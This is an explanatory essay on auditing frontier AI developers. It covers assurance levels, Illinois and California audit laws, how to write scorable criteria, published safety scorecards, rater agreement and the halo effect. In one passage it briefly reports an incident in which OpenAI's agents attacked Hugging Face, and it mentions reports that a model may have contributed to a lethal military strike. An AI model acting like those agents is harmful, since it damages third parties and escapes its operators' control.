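# Expert judgement and measurable indicators in auditing frontier AI safety

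## What a frontier AI safety audit has to judge

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In an audit, outsiders compare the company's systems or practices with stated criteria and report what they find. The case for audits starts with the damage that the most capable models could do, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by attacking a computer network without human oversight. The companies hold most of the evidence on how likely that is. They test their own models, but they also compete to release them, so everyone else has a reason to want a second opinion.

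Definitions of frontier AI differ. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, covers any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have preferred criteria that are easier to measure. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places its audit duty on developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small company with an unusually efficient training method could therefore have a system within a year of the best and still be exempt from the Illinois audit duty.

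A criterion is a written statement of what must be true for a developer to earn a given score. Some criteria can be assessed with a measurable indicator, which is a quantity that any competent party following the written procedure would measure at nearly the same value. One example is the number of days between testers' first use of a model and its release, provided the procedure specifies which version counts and what "release" means. Other criteria need a scored judgement, which is an expert's rating on a defined scale. The expert must cite evidence for the rating, and a second expert must be able to check it. If an audit combines the ratings of several outside experts into its score, those experts are its panel.

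Published scorecards use the word "indicator" loosely. In the AI Safety Index, a set of grades that the Future of Life Institute issues for AI companies, many "indicators" are topics on which reviewers form an opinion. Writing an opinion as a number doesn't make it a measurement. If two panels with the same instructions and evidence give a developer 3.4 and 2.1 out of 5, those scores are still judgements.

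### Four objects of audit

An auditor may examine four things. The first is what a model does when someone gives it a task. The second is the safeguards around the model: filters that block certain requests, limits on who may use it, and the security that protects its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any filters). The third is what the developer has promised in writing, chiefly in its safety framework, the published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks. The fourth is what the developer's staff did when they had to apply that policy. Measurement can settle only some of the questions that each of these raises.

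| Object | A measurement can settle | An expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | In what share of 200 runs does the model complete a fixed set of hacking tasks? | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do? |
| The safeguards | What share of a fixed list of forbidden requests does the deployed filter block? | Would the safeguards stop a skilled attacker with several weeks to spare? |
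| The written commitments | How many days after changing its framework did the developer publish the change? | Is the threshold for halting a release clear enough that the developer could fail it? |
| The organisation's conduct | Does every release in the past year have a completed checklist dated before launch? | Could the safety staff, in practice, have delayed a launch? |

Some items in the middle column also require judgement. Illinois, for example, gives developers 30 days to publish any "material" change to the framework, so somebody has to decide which changes are material. Experts can support the judgements in the right-hand column with evidence. An expert who doubts that the safety staff could have delayed a launch can point to decision records and interviews, and a second expert can read the same records.

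Good results on one object are weak evidence about the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a finding about one part of a company as if it settled the risk from the whole. An auditor may test the flagship product thoroughly while a research version with fewer restrictions runs inside the company. The developer may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once a program chains many of its actions together, and a well-guarded public interface does not protect weights stored on poorly guarded servers. In all of these cases the measurement can be accurate. The error comes in inferring a claim from the result, and that inference usually takes judgement.

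(Brundage and colleagues carve up the subject differently, into models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They include hardware because a large training run that nobody announced could matter more than anything in the public product.)

### How much the auditor can see

How safe that step is depends heavily on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level rates the audit, not the developer, so a high-level audit could establish with great confidence that the developer's safeguards are very poor.

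AAL-1, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The auditor has black-box access, sending inputs through a programming interface and reading the outputs without seeing the model's internals. They also get several versions of the model, can see its intermediate reasoning, and can switch off the blocking filters. They learn about the organisation mostly from the company itself, through documents, written assurances and a few interviews. This supports the conclusion that "we found no glaring problem in what we examined". The audit can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it will probably miss those that take sophisticated effort to elicit, along with any gap between the company's documents and its practice.

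At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the audit takes months and the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor gets "gray-box" access (a partial view of the system's internals), samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, governance decisions, and the developer's safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe). The auditor also reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. This is enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

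AAL-3, high assurance, removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors stay for years, have white-box (full) access to all models, and may examine any system, process or decision. They should uncover most concealment, though a company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might still escape detection. AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to withstand even a well-funded effort to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It would require several independently chosen audit teams, tamper-evident logs, physical checks on hardware and unannounced inspections.

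In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as achievable immediately, at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, and AAL-2 as achievable by about the middle of the year, at $1 million or more. They say the upper two levels might be achievable in 2027 if heavy investment starts soon, but mark the date for each as uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

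Deeper access lets auditors measure some things they would otherwise have to judge. At AAL-1, the auditor has to trust that the company ran its tests as described, while at AAL-2 the auditor can rerun a sample and compare the results. At AAL-3, a full account of computing power could settle whether any training run above an agreed size went undisclosed. But AAL-3 also includes an assessment of the company's safety culture, and it is hard to see what an auditor would count to measure that. More access therefore doesn't steadily reduce the need for expert judgement, because it also raises questions that an auditor at AAL-1 can't address.

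### What the law asks of auditors

There is a fair amount of agreement on which risks to examine. Brundage and colleagues name four: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and wider social effects such as addiction. They find that these largely match the risks covered by developers' own policies, state laws in California and New York, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Auditors still need a rule for scoring these risks, which the American statutes on auditing mostly leave to someone else to write.

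Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining each deviation. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

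The auditor can check some requirements exactly, such as whether the developer reported a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Applying the word "substantially" takes judgement, and auditing standards won't help much because they chiefly govern how an auditor gathers and documents evidence. The scope of the audit is also open to different readings. Levi and colleagues take it to cover the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Act, whereas the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements for the developer's safety framework. On Wilson Sonsini's narrower reading, the auditor would have less to say about, for instance, late incident reports.

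Outsiders will also find the auditor's judgement hard to check. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. A second expert who wanted to test the auditor's judgement might not be able to see the evidence behind it.

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two bills that regulate auditors more than audits. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating them, and the criteria in the statute concern an organisation's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026),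 would have had a state commission write standards for assessing AI systems. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes two tiers, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that go substantially beyond it. Legislators removed this plan, so two designated organisations could legally examine the same developer with different metrics and reach different results.

AB 1405, the companion bill, allows only registered auditors to assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires these auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Two provisions address the quality of the audit, though neither defines a passing result. An auditor must file a procedure that includes the basis for any claims it makes about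 the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, and its report must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access it had.

### Adequate for what?

A frontier AI safety audit might well include the criterion "outside testers had adequate access to the model before release". The audit can specify who counts as an outside tester (a firm that the developer pays may still count as independent under both California laws), which version of the model they must have had, and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. "Adequate" is harder to define, because access can only be adequate for a particular purpose.

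Suppose a developer gives a testing group ten working days to test a near-final version of its model with the safety filters on. One expert rates the access adequate because the group finished every test it had planned. Another rates it inadequate because the group couldn't learn what the model would do if the filters failed. The experts agree on the facts, so counting the days more carefully wouldn't settle their disagreement. They disagree because the first wants to know whether the product behaves well as shipped, while the second wants to know how much harm it could do in the worst case.

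Brundage and colleagues agree with the second expert on that last question, arguing that putting an upper bound on a system's risks depends on testing versions without guardrails. They ask that auditors have "adequate time" to design, run and analyse their work, but give no figure beyond the rough durations of the four levels. The statutes also use terms that require judgement. Illinois requires developers to hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" to the audit, according to Wilson Sonsini, and in California an auditor has to decide which gaps in its access were "material".

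METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article published by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues allow for an entire AAL-1 engagement. METR had this access after an incident rather than before a release, but the case shows that an auditor can have plenty of access and still depend on the audited company for all of it. Here too, no measurement will settle whether that dependence counts against adequacy or belongs under a separate criterion on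 independence.

An audit could define "adequate" access to a model with a number, such as at least twenty working days. Anyone could check whether a developer met that requirement, but the developer could meet it by providing a weaker version of the model for twenty days. The audit could instead have a panel judge whether access was adequate. The panel may well notice the weaker version, but its members may also disagree with each other, or rate the developer higher or lower for reasons that have little to do with access.

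## Writing criteria that a panel can score

Whoever writes the criteria can prevent some of this disagreement before the panel sees any evidence. The work has six steps:

1. State the property that the score should reflect, and the decision that it should inform.
2. Split the property until an expert can judge each part alone. If a developer could do well on one half of a criterion and badly on the other, it is really two criteria.
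3. Say what evidence counts, and what an expert should do when it is missing.
4. Write an anchor for every point on the scale, meaning a description or example that fixes what the point means.
5. Set the weights, which determine how far a good score on one part can make up for a bad score on another.
6. Try the draft on two developers that have little in common, such as a company that runs its models on its own servers and one that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

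The order matters because an anchor for "good access" is useless until somebody has decided what the access is for, and weighting overlapping criteria counts the same fact twice.

### What makes a criterion suitable

Accountants also vouch for things other than financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report, and they have a test for whether a criterion is fit to use. It comes from the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a 2013 standard that the profession calls ISAE 3000. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.) "Suitable criteria" have five characteristics:

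- Relevance: the resulting information helps its intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: it leaves out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, adds that the practitioners should be similarly qualified.
- Neutrality: the results are free from bias.
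- Understandability: the intended users can follow the results.

The criterion "has a strong safety culture" does badly on nearly all of these. It is loosely relevant, since staff who hide bad news can defeat any written policy, but a regulator who reads that a developer's culture is strong still doesn't know whether to inspect its next launch. Nobody can check completeness, because the criterion doesn't define culture. One expert may look only at whistleblower protection and another only at how managers earn their bonuses, and both will have followed the instructions. The criterion is unreliable for the same reason, because two auditors could read the same interviews and reach opposite findings. The word "strong" threatens neutrality, because it leaves an auditor free to reward executives who talk about danger the way the auditor does. A reader who sees a culture score of 4 out of 5 can't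 tell what the company did to earn it.

Splitting the criterion into narrower questions helps because an expert can cite records for each one. An auditor could ask whether staff can report a safety concern to someone outside their own chain of command, what the company did about each concern it received in the past year, and whether anyone who raised a concern later lost pay or position. These questions won't cover everything people mean by culture, and there may be no suitable criterion for the rest. The IAASB allows an auditor to report only on the aspects that have suitable criteria, though the report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the whole subject.

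The standard for suitable criteria is the same at every level of assurance, so an AAL-1 audit that lasts a few weeks may not use vaguer criteria than an AAL-3 audit that lasts years. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. (The phrase "substantially complied" in the Illinois act looks like such a sign.) Criteria that auditors or scorecard developers write themselves get no such presumption, so somebody has to test whether they are suitable. The IAASB also has more confidence in an engagement when the people who will use the findings helped to choose the criteria. Under California's SB 813, the organisations that want to do the verifying propose the criteria first.

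### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, splits its assessment of safety frameworks into 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) used these criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* to score the published frameworks of twelve developers. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

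Each criterion has a checklist. For the criterion that a developer has defined its risk tolerance at least in words, for example, the framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as economic damage for cyberattacks and as deaths for biological weapons. The scorers then place the framework on a scale that is the same for all 65 criteria:

| Score | Wording of the anchor | What the scorer should find |
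|---|---|---|
| 0% | "not mentioned at all" | No sign that the developer has considered the matter |
| 10% | "barely acknowledged with minimal reference" | Awareness, with almost no detail |
| 25% | "partially addressed with limited information" | Early thinking, with sparse detail |
| 50% | "moderately addressed with decent information" | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | "well addressed with substantial detail" | A thorough approach with minor gaps |
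| 90% | "addressed excellently with comprehensive detail" | A complete and mature approach that covers unusual cases |
| 100% | "fulfilled to the highest possible standard" | Exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The steps are smaller at the ends because, Stelling and colleagues argue, it takes more precision to tell nothing from almost nothing than to tell two middling frameworks apart. The middle anchors are weakly worded. "Partially" and "moderately" do little to separate 25% from 50%, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary isn't always sharp. The checklists separate the two levels better than these words do. The full anchors from 50% upwards also refer to how well the developer has implemented a practice, but the scorers read only the frameworks and couldn't see what anyone had implemented.

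One researcher gave the first scores in three of the groups, and a second did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers started from a colleague's score, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings would be. But SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for every pair, more than 100,000 words in total, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it.

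The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. (An appendix puts some totals a point higher.) These scores look worse than they are because they measure developers against the practices of long-established dangerous industries, a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A developer that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score only 51%. All twelve scored zero on the criterion for a risk tolerance expressed entirely in numbers. Two of the top three scores need caveats. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 version of its policy that was scored, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

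The weights reflect SaferAI's view of what matters, and their effect is hard to see until one multiplies them through. A board committee that oversees risk decisions counts for 2.5% of the total, compared with 0.75% for having third parties replicate the developer's tests of how dangerous a model is. Auditors mainly concerned with outside testing would probably want to reverse those two weights.

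The most important limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A developer can earn a high score for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for committing to outside audits even if it then hires auditors who lack the necessary expertise. A developer may also break its commitments. On the three criteria for culture (tone from the top, risk culture, and staff's freedom to speak up), xAI averaged 58%, second only to Anthropic. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's properties and test results.

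Judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work, which an auditor might have but SaferAI didn't. The 65 criteria suit a reviewer without that material, so an auditor with AAL-2 access who simply adopted them would leave most of that access unused.

### Letters, three points, and yes or no

SaferAI built partly on an earlier rubric that it considered too general, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). That rubric has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Under these it lists 21 "indicators", most of them questions that need an opinion, such as whether the framework contains "adequate safety margins". Graders give each criterion a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They could do this in a survey, a survey combined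 with a workshop, or an audit with access to confidential information.

The rubric keeps the content that SaferAI's method loses. It assesses credibility, the likelihood that the framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it, which is what most readers want to know. But its grades are harder to agree on, because each letter combines three judgements: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes. A D means partial satisfaction, major room for improvement and too little effort, so no grade fits a framework that an expert finds only partly satisfactory but backed by serious effort. Alaga and colleagues expected inconsistent scores, especially in the middle tiers, and encouraged others to find indicators that are easier to assess. They graded only hypothetical frameworks,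 so their paper contains no evidence of how far real graders would agree.

Alaga and colleagues also left the criteria unweighted and advised against a single overall grade, because an average can hide a critical failure on any scorecard. If an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0, a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria would average 3.6, between a B and a C, even though it wouldn't work. They suggest multiplying the scores for three groups of criteria (effectiveness, adherence and assurance), so that a zero in one group gives a zero overall. Their formula multiplies each group's score by a weight, but this only rescales every developer's result by the same amount. To make one group count for more, its score would have to be raised to a higher power than the others.

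*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, uses the oldest and quickest of these designs. On 27 October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. Fifteen researchers, several of them from Cambridge, scored the policies against the practices. A company gets 2 points if it "meets best practice", 1 if it "maybe" does and 0 if it fails. At least two people checked each score. Scores ranged from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic.

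A three-point scale gives scorers fewer chances to differ and lets a group finish quickly. But a score of 1, "maybe", describes the scorer's uncertainty, so a company that clearly does half of what the government recommends gets the same score as one whose policy nobody can interpret. In the review, all six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a hint that its wording was too broad. When every developer passes a criterion, the writer has to check whether it has this problem or describes something they all do well.

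In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, a method inspired by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Sixteen companies had signed up to the commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and the security of model weights. A company scored 1 if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers aimed to leave less room for opinion by giving scorers one clear distinction to make at a time. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%.

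Two members of the team independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), before the whole team settled the rest. The other three designs have no published agreement rates, so we can't tell how much the yes-or-no format improved agreement. Even with only two possible scores, the scorers disagreed on almost one pair in four, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to how unevenly the companies document their work. Reducing the number of points on a scale doesn't make a vague criterion clearer. For example, Meta earned the point for "protecting children" by working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because the scorers had decided to credit any constructive step.

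The format also discards much information, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A 0 can mean that the company did nothing, that it published too little, or that the search missed the document. A 1 can mean that the question didn't apply. Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it passed all four indicators on watermarking by default. Without them, it would have satisfied 20 of 26 indicators and scored 77% instead of 80%. A third option, "not applicable", would have avoided this with little loss of agreement.

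### Rewriting the access criterion

Two of these studies use measures close to the criterion "outside testers had adequate access to the model before release", but their results differ widely. One of SaferAI's criteria covers commitments to have outsiders look for unknown risks, including details of their time and access and a justification of why these are adequate. Eleven of the twelve developers scored 0% and Amazon scored 10%. Wang and colleagues have an indicator for external red-teaming, which half of their sixteen companies passed. SaferAI assessed what developers promise in their frameworks, while Wang and colleagues assessed whether any organised outside testing took place. A company could fail the first measure and pass the second whether or not it gave testers adequate access.

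To rewrite the criterion, the author first has to state the property. The two experts who disagreed about ten days of testing had different purposes in mind, so the author has to choose one for the new version: *before release, outside testers were in a position to find the most serious harm the model could contribute to*. "Release" means the first day on which anyone outside the company, apart from the testers, can use the model. An audit that also covers use by the company's own staff needs another criterion with an earlier date.

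Testers' access has three parts: which version of the model they had, whether they could get past its safeguards, and how long they had to test it. A developer could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. The testers' skill and their independence from the developer also matter, but they aren't part of access and should have their own criteria.

The evidence for the version is the identifier of the model the testers used and the developer's record of later changes. The evidence for the safeguards is the access settings, confirmed by the testers. The evidence for time is a test plan the testers wrote before they knew the deadline. Testers who know they have ten days will plan ten days' work, so finishing it proves very little. A developer's blog post saying that experts tested the model isn't enough by itself. If the evidence is missing, the expert should record "not established"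 and leave the score blank, so that nobody mistakes missing records for missing access.

| Score | Version | Safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No outside tester used the model before release | No outside tester used the model before release | No outside tester used the model before release |
| 1 | An earlier version, with no record of later changes | All safeguards stayed on | Testers finished less than half of their plan |
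| 2 | An earlier version, with recorded changes that were likely to affect the test results | The developer switched off some filters | Testers finished at least half of their plan, but not all of it |
| 3 | An earlier version, with only recorded changes that were unlikely to affect the results | The developer switched off all filters, but the model still refused some requests, as its training had taught it to | Testers finished their plan but had no time to follow up surprises |
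| 4 | The version that the developer released | Testers also had a version trained not to refuse | Testers finished their plan and had time to follow up surprises before the developer decided to release |

Experts still have to use judgement, especially when deciding whether a late round of training was likely to affect the results. But they can now point to an entry in the record of changes that a second expert can also read.

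The panel shouldn't average the three scores, because testers can't make up for having the wrong model by studying it for longer. The developer that provided a near-final model for ten days with the filters on scores 3, 1 and 3, an average of 2.3, if the later changes were minor and the testers finished their plan. A developer that provided a much weaker early version for twenty days, with no record of later changes, might score 1, 4 and 4, an average of 3. Neither gave its testers a good chance of finding the worst harm. If the overall score is the lowest of the three, both developers get 1. Publishing all three scores alongside the overall score shows each developer what to fix.

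The last step is to try the table on two different kinds of developer. It works for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but the safeguards column is ambiguous for a company that publishes its weights. Such a company may have no filters, only a model trained to refuse some requests. If testers used that model as it was, one expert could give a 1 because every existing safeguard stayed on, and another could give a 3 because no filters were running. The correct score is 1, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so testers who saw only the refusing version didn't see the worst it could do. A note under the table fixes this problem. When a developer publishes its weights, the panel skips scores 2 and 3 for safeguards, and gives a 4 only if the testers had a version that didn't refuse or the means to make one.

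## Telling a scored judgement from a value-laden impression

Good anchors narrow an expert's choices, but an expert who admires a developer can still pick the higher of two plausible scores. A value-laden impression is a rating based partly on the evidence and partly on the rater's undeclared preferences or general opinion of the developer. A scored judgement and a value-laden impression may both appear as a 3 on a scorecard, so an auditor can only tell them apart by reading the reasons for the score.

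### Five tests for a rating

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of conduct for researchers who make claims about AI safety. They should match the strength of a claim to its evidence, state what would show them to be wrong, disclose conflicts of interest, and document their work so that others can reconstruct it. Most of this carries over to an expert's rating. With the anchor added, it gives an auditor five questions to ask:

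1. Does the justification cite specific evidence, such as a dated record?
2. Does it apply the anchor for the score, and not some other standard?
3. Does it name evidence that would have changed the score?
4. Could a second expert with the same documents retrace the steps?
5. Does it declare the expert's value choices and any stake in the result?

Take the developer that gave its testers ten working days with the filters on. Suppose two experts score the safeguards part of the access criterion, where 1 means that all safeguards stayed on and 2 means that the developer switched off some filters. One expert writes:

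> Score: 2. This company takes outside testing more seriously than its rivals do and chose excellent testers. Access was reasonable but could have gone further.

The other writes:

> I gave tester access a score of 1, which has the anchor "All safeguards stayed on". The access log shows the filters running on every tester account for the first nine days, and the lead tester confirmed this. A log entry showing any filter switched off would raise the score to 2. The log for the tenth day is missing, so I took the lead tester's word for that day. I would have wanted the log itself before giving a higher score, because overstating access could lead a regulator to rely on a test that had no chance of finding the worst harm. I have never worked for the developer or the testers.

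The justification for the 2 fails every test. It contains no evidence about safeguards, and the skill of the testers belongs under a different criterion. "Reasonable" isn't in any of the anchors. The expert never mentions the filters, so no fact about them could change the score, and a colleague who disagreed would have nothing to check. The expert may be right to think well of the company, but that has nothing to do with the question.

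The justification for the score of 1 passes. A colleague might still object to taking the lead tester's word for the tenth day, but would know exactly what they disagreed about. Passing means that a second expert can find the mistake if there is one. It doesn't prove that the score is right, since somebody could have altered the log.

An auditor can also run the third test as a small experiment. The auditor changes one fact, so that the log shows the filters off from day three, and the expert scores the case again. If the score doesn't change, it wasn't based on the log. The auditor could instead keep the facts and hide the developer's name, though an experienced reviewer will often guess it because the industry is so small.

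Published ratings can do reasonably well on these tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses a percentage scale like SaferAI's, gives Google DeepMind 50% on whether it used risk modelling to show that its thresholds keep risk within tolerance. The evaluators credit the company with listing more detailed inputs to its safety cases than other developers do. They mark it down for reasons that show a reader what would raise the score: it gives no numerical confidence level or safety margin, and risk modelling should come before the AI model is developed.

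The same entry contains a value choice. Google DeepMind may treat a release as less risky if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. The evaluators object that this ties the standard to industry practice instead of to the absolute level of risk. An expert who thinks a developer should answer only for the risk it adds would disagree and might reasonably give a higher score. Because the evaluators wrote down their objection, that expert can separate it from the rest of the entry.

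Admitting limits is much easier for an author than submitting to a check. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' behaviour acceptable to people) and found that nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, while none had an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result is still a reason for auditors to have a second expert retrace some of the ratings rather than rely on admitted limits.

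### The halo effect

An expert can give a passable reason for each score and still let one overall impression push all of them up or down. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of separate qualities in their subordinates, such as physique and intelligence, were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. In an audit, the warning sign is that a developer gets nearly the same score on largely unrelated criteria.

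In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) looked for this sign in ratings from a global bank. The bank's innovation laboratory assembled a panel to compare ten platforms for building AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions in other software. The panel watched live demonstrations, which the laboratory had helped the vendors prepare, and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including memory, planning, support for open protocols and ease of use.

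To see how far the nine dimensions moved together, Ali and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the platforms' scores on dimension $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the dimensions were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the separate variances, and alpha would be zero. In the bank's data, the separate variances add up to about 26, but the variance of the totals is about 198. That gives an alpha of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Eight of the nine dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, while ease of use had a correlation of 0.66.

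People who design a test of one ability want a high alpha because it suggests that all the questions measure the same thing, but the bank wanted to measure nine different things. Ali and colleagues conclude that its rubric measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine", and that the panel was mostly scoring how impressive the demonstration was.

They are probably right, but the data allow other explanations. A vendor with good engineers may well build both good memory and good planning. Each dimension is also part of the total, which raises the correlation a little. The platforms also fell into a strong group and two weaker ones, with an 18.7-point gap below the strong group, and a gap that size produces high correlations on almost any dimension that separates the groups. The most serious problem is that the bank kept only average scores, so nobody can check whether the panellists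 who scored a platform's memory most generously also scored its planning most generously.

Safety scorecards have the same ambiguity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the French company Mistral an F in five of six domains. The reviewers' low general opinion of Mistral could have pulled down its grades, a reverse halo effect. But Mistral also has no published safety framework and didn't answer the institute's survey, and those facts alone could lower its grades in several domains.

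Ali and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence for each dimension, and scoring the dimensions in separate sessions or giving them to different sub-panels. Using different people also helps to identify why scores on unlike criteria move together. If they still do so when nobody has rated more than one criterion, the developer is probably good or bad across the board. If the correlation weakens, much of it was due to the halo effect.

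### Which criteria count, and for how much

An expert who scores each criterion on its own evidence still works from a list that someone else chose. Two of the AI Safety Index's 37 items show how a list can reflect values that are not visible in any individual rating.

The item "Military Use of AI", new in the Summer 2026 edition, covers how far a company supplies armed forces and the policies and safeguards that govern this work. Much of the evidence is plain fact. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in June 2025. Other evidence is contested. Newspaper reports suggested that Anthropic's model Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its evidence, Anthropic had neither confirmed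 nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating. The institute warned reviewers that the evidence varied in strength.

Whether supplying an army should lower a company's safety grade is a value choice, and reviewers got no instruction on it. The A to F anchors for the domain, Current Harms, cover safety failures, resistance to attack and control of serious harms, but not military work. One reviewer could fail any company that sells to the Pentagon while another ignored military work, and both would be following the anchors. The published findings suggest that reviewers treated companies unevenly. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements", although the evidence also covered defence work at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Minab reports may explain the difference, but the published comments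 don't show whether they do.

Defenders of the item have a good case. A model that makes mistakes when someone uses it to choose targets can kill people, which is among the most serious current harms. The item also records whether companies keep to their own limits. Leaving it out would be a value choice too, because it would mean treating military deaths as someone else's responsibility. Companies reply that their military work protects people. Anthropic, Google and Meta describe it as helping democracies defend themselves, and Mistral's chief executive argues that defence ministries have more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how to use the technology.

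A panel of AI experts has no special authority to settle that argument, but it could score narrower questions on which both sides might agree. One is whether a developer can find out how a military customer used its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already provided evidence on this by conceding that he didn't know how the company's system had been used in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children.

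The other item records who has signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Recording this takes almost no judgement, because two people who checked the list of names would get the same answer. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed. None of these companies' leaders had, but the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai had.

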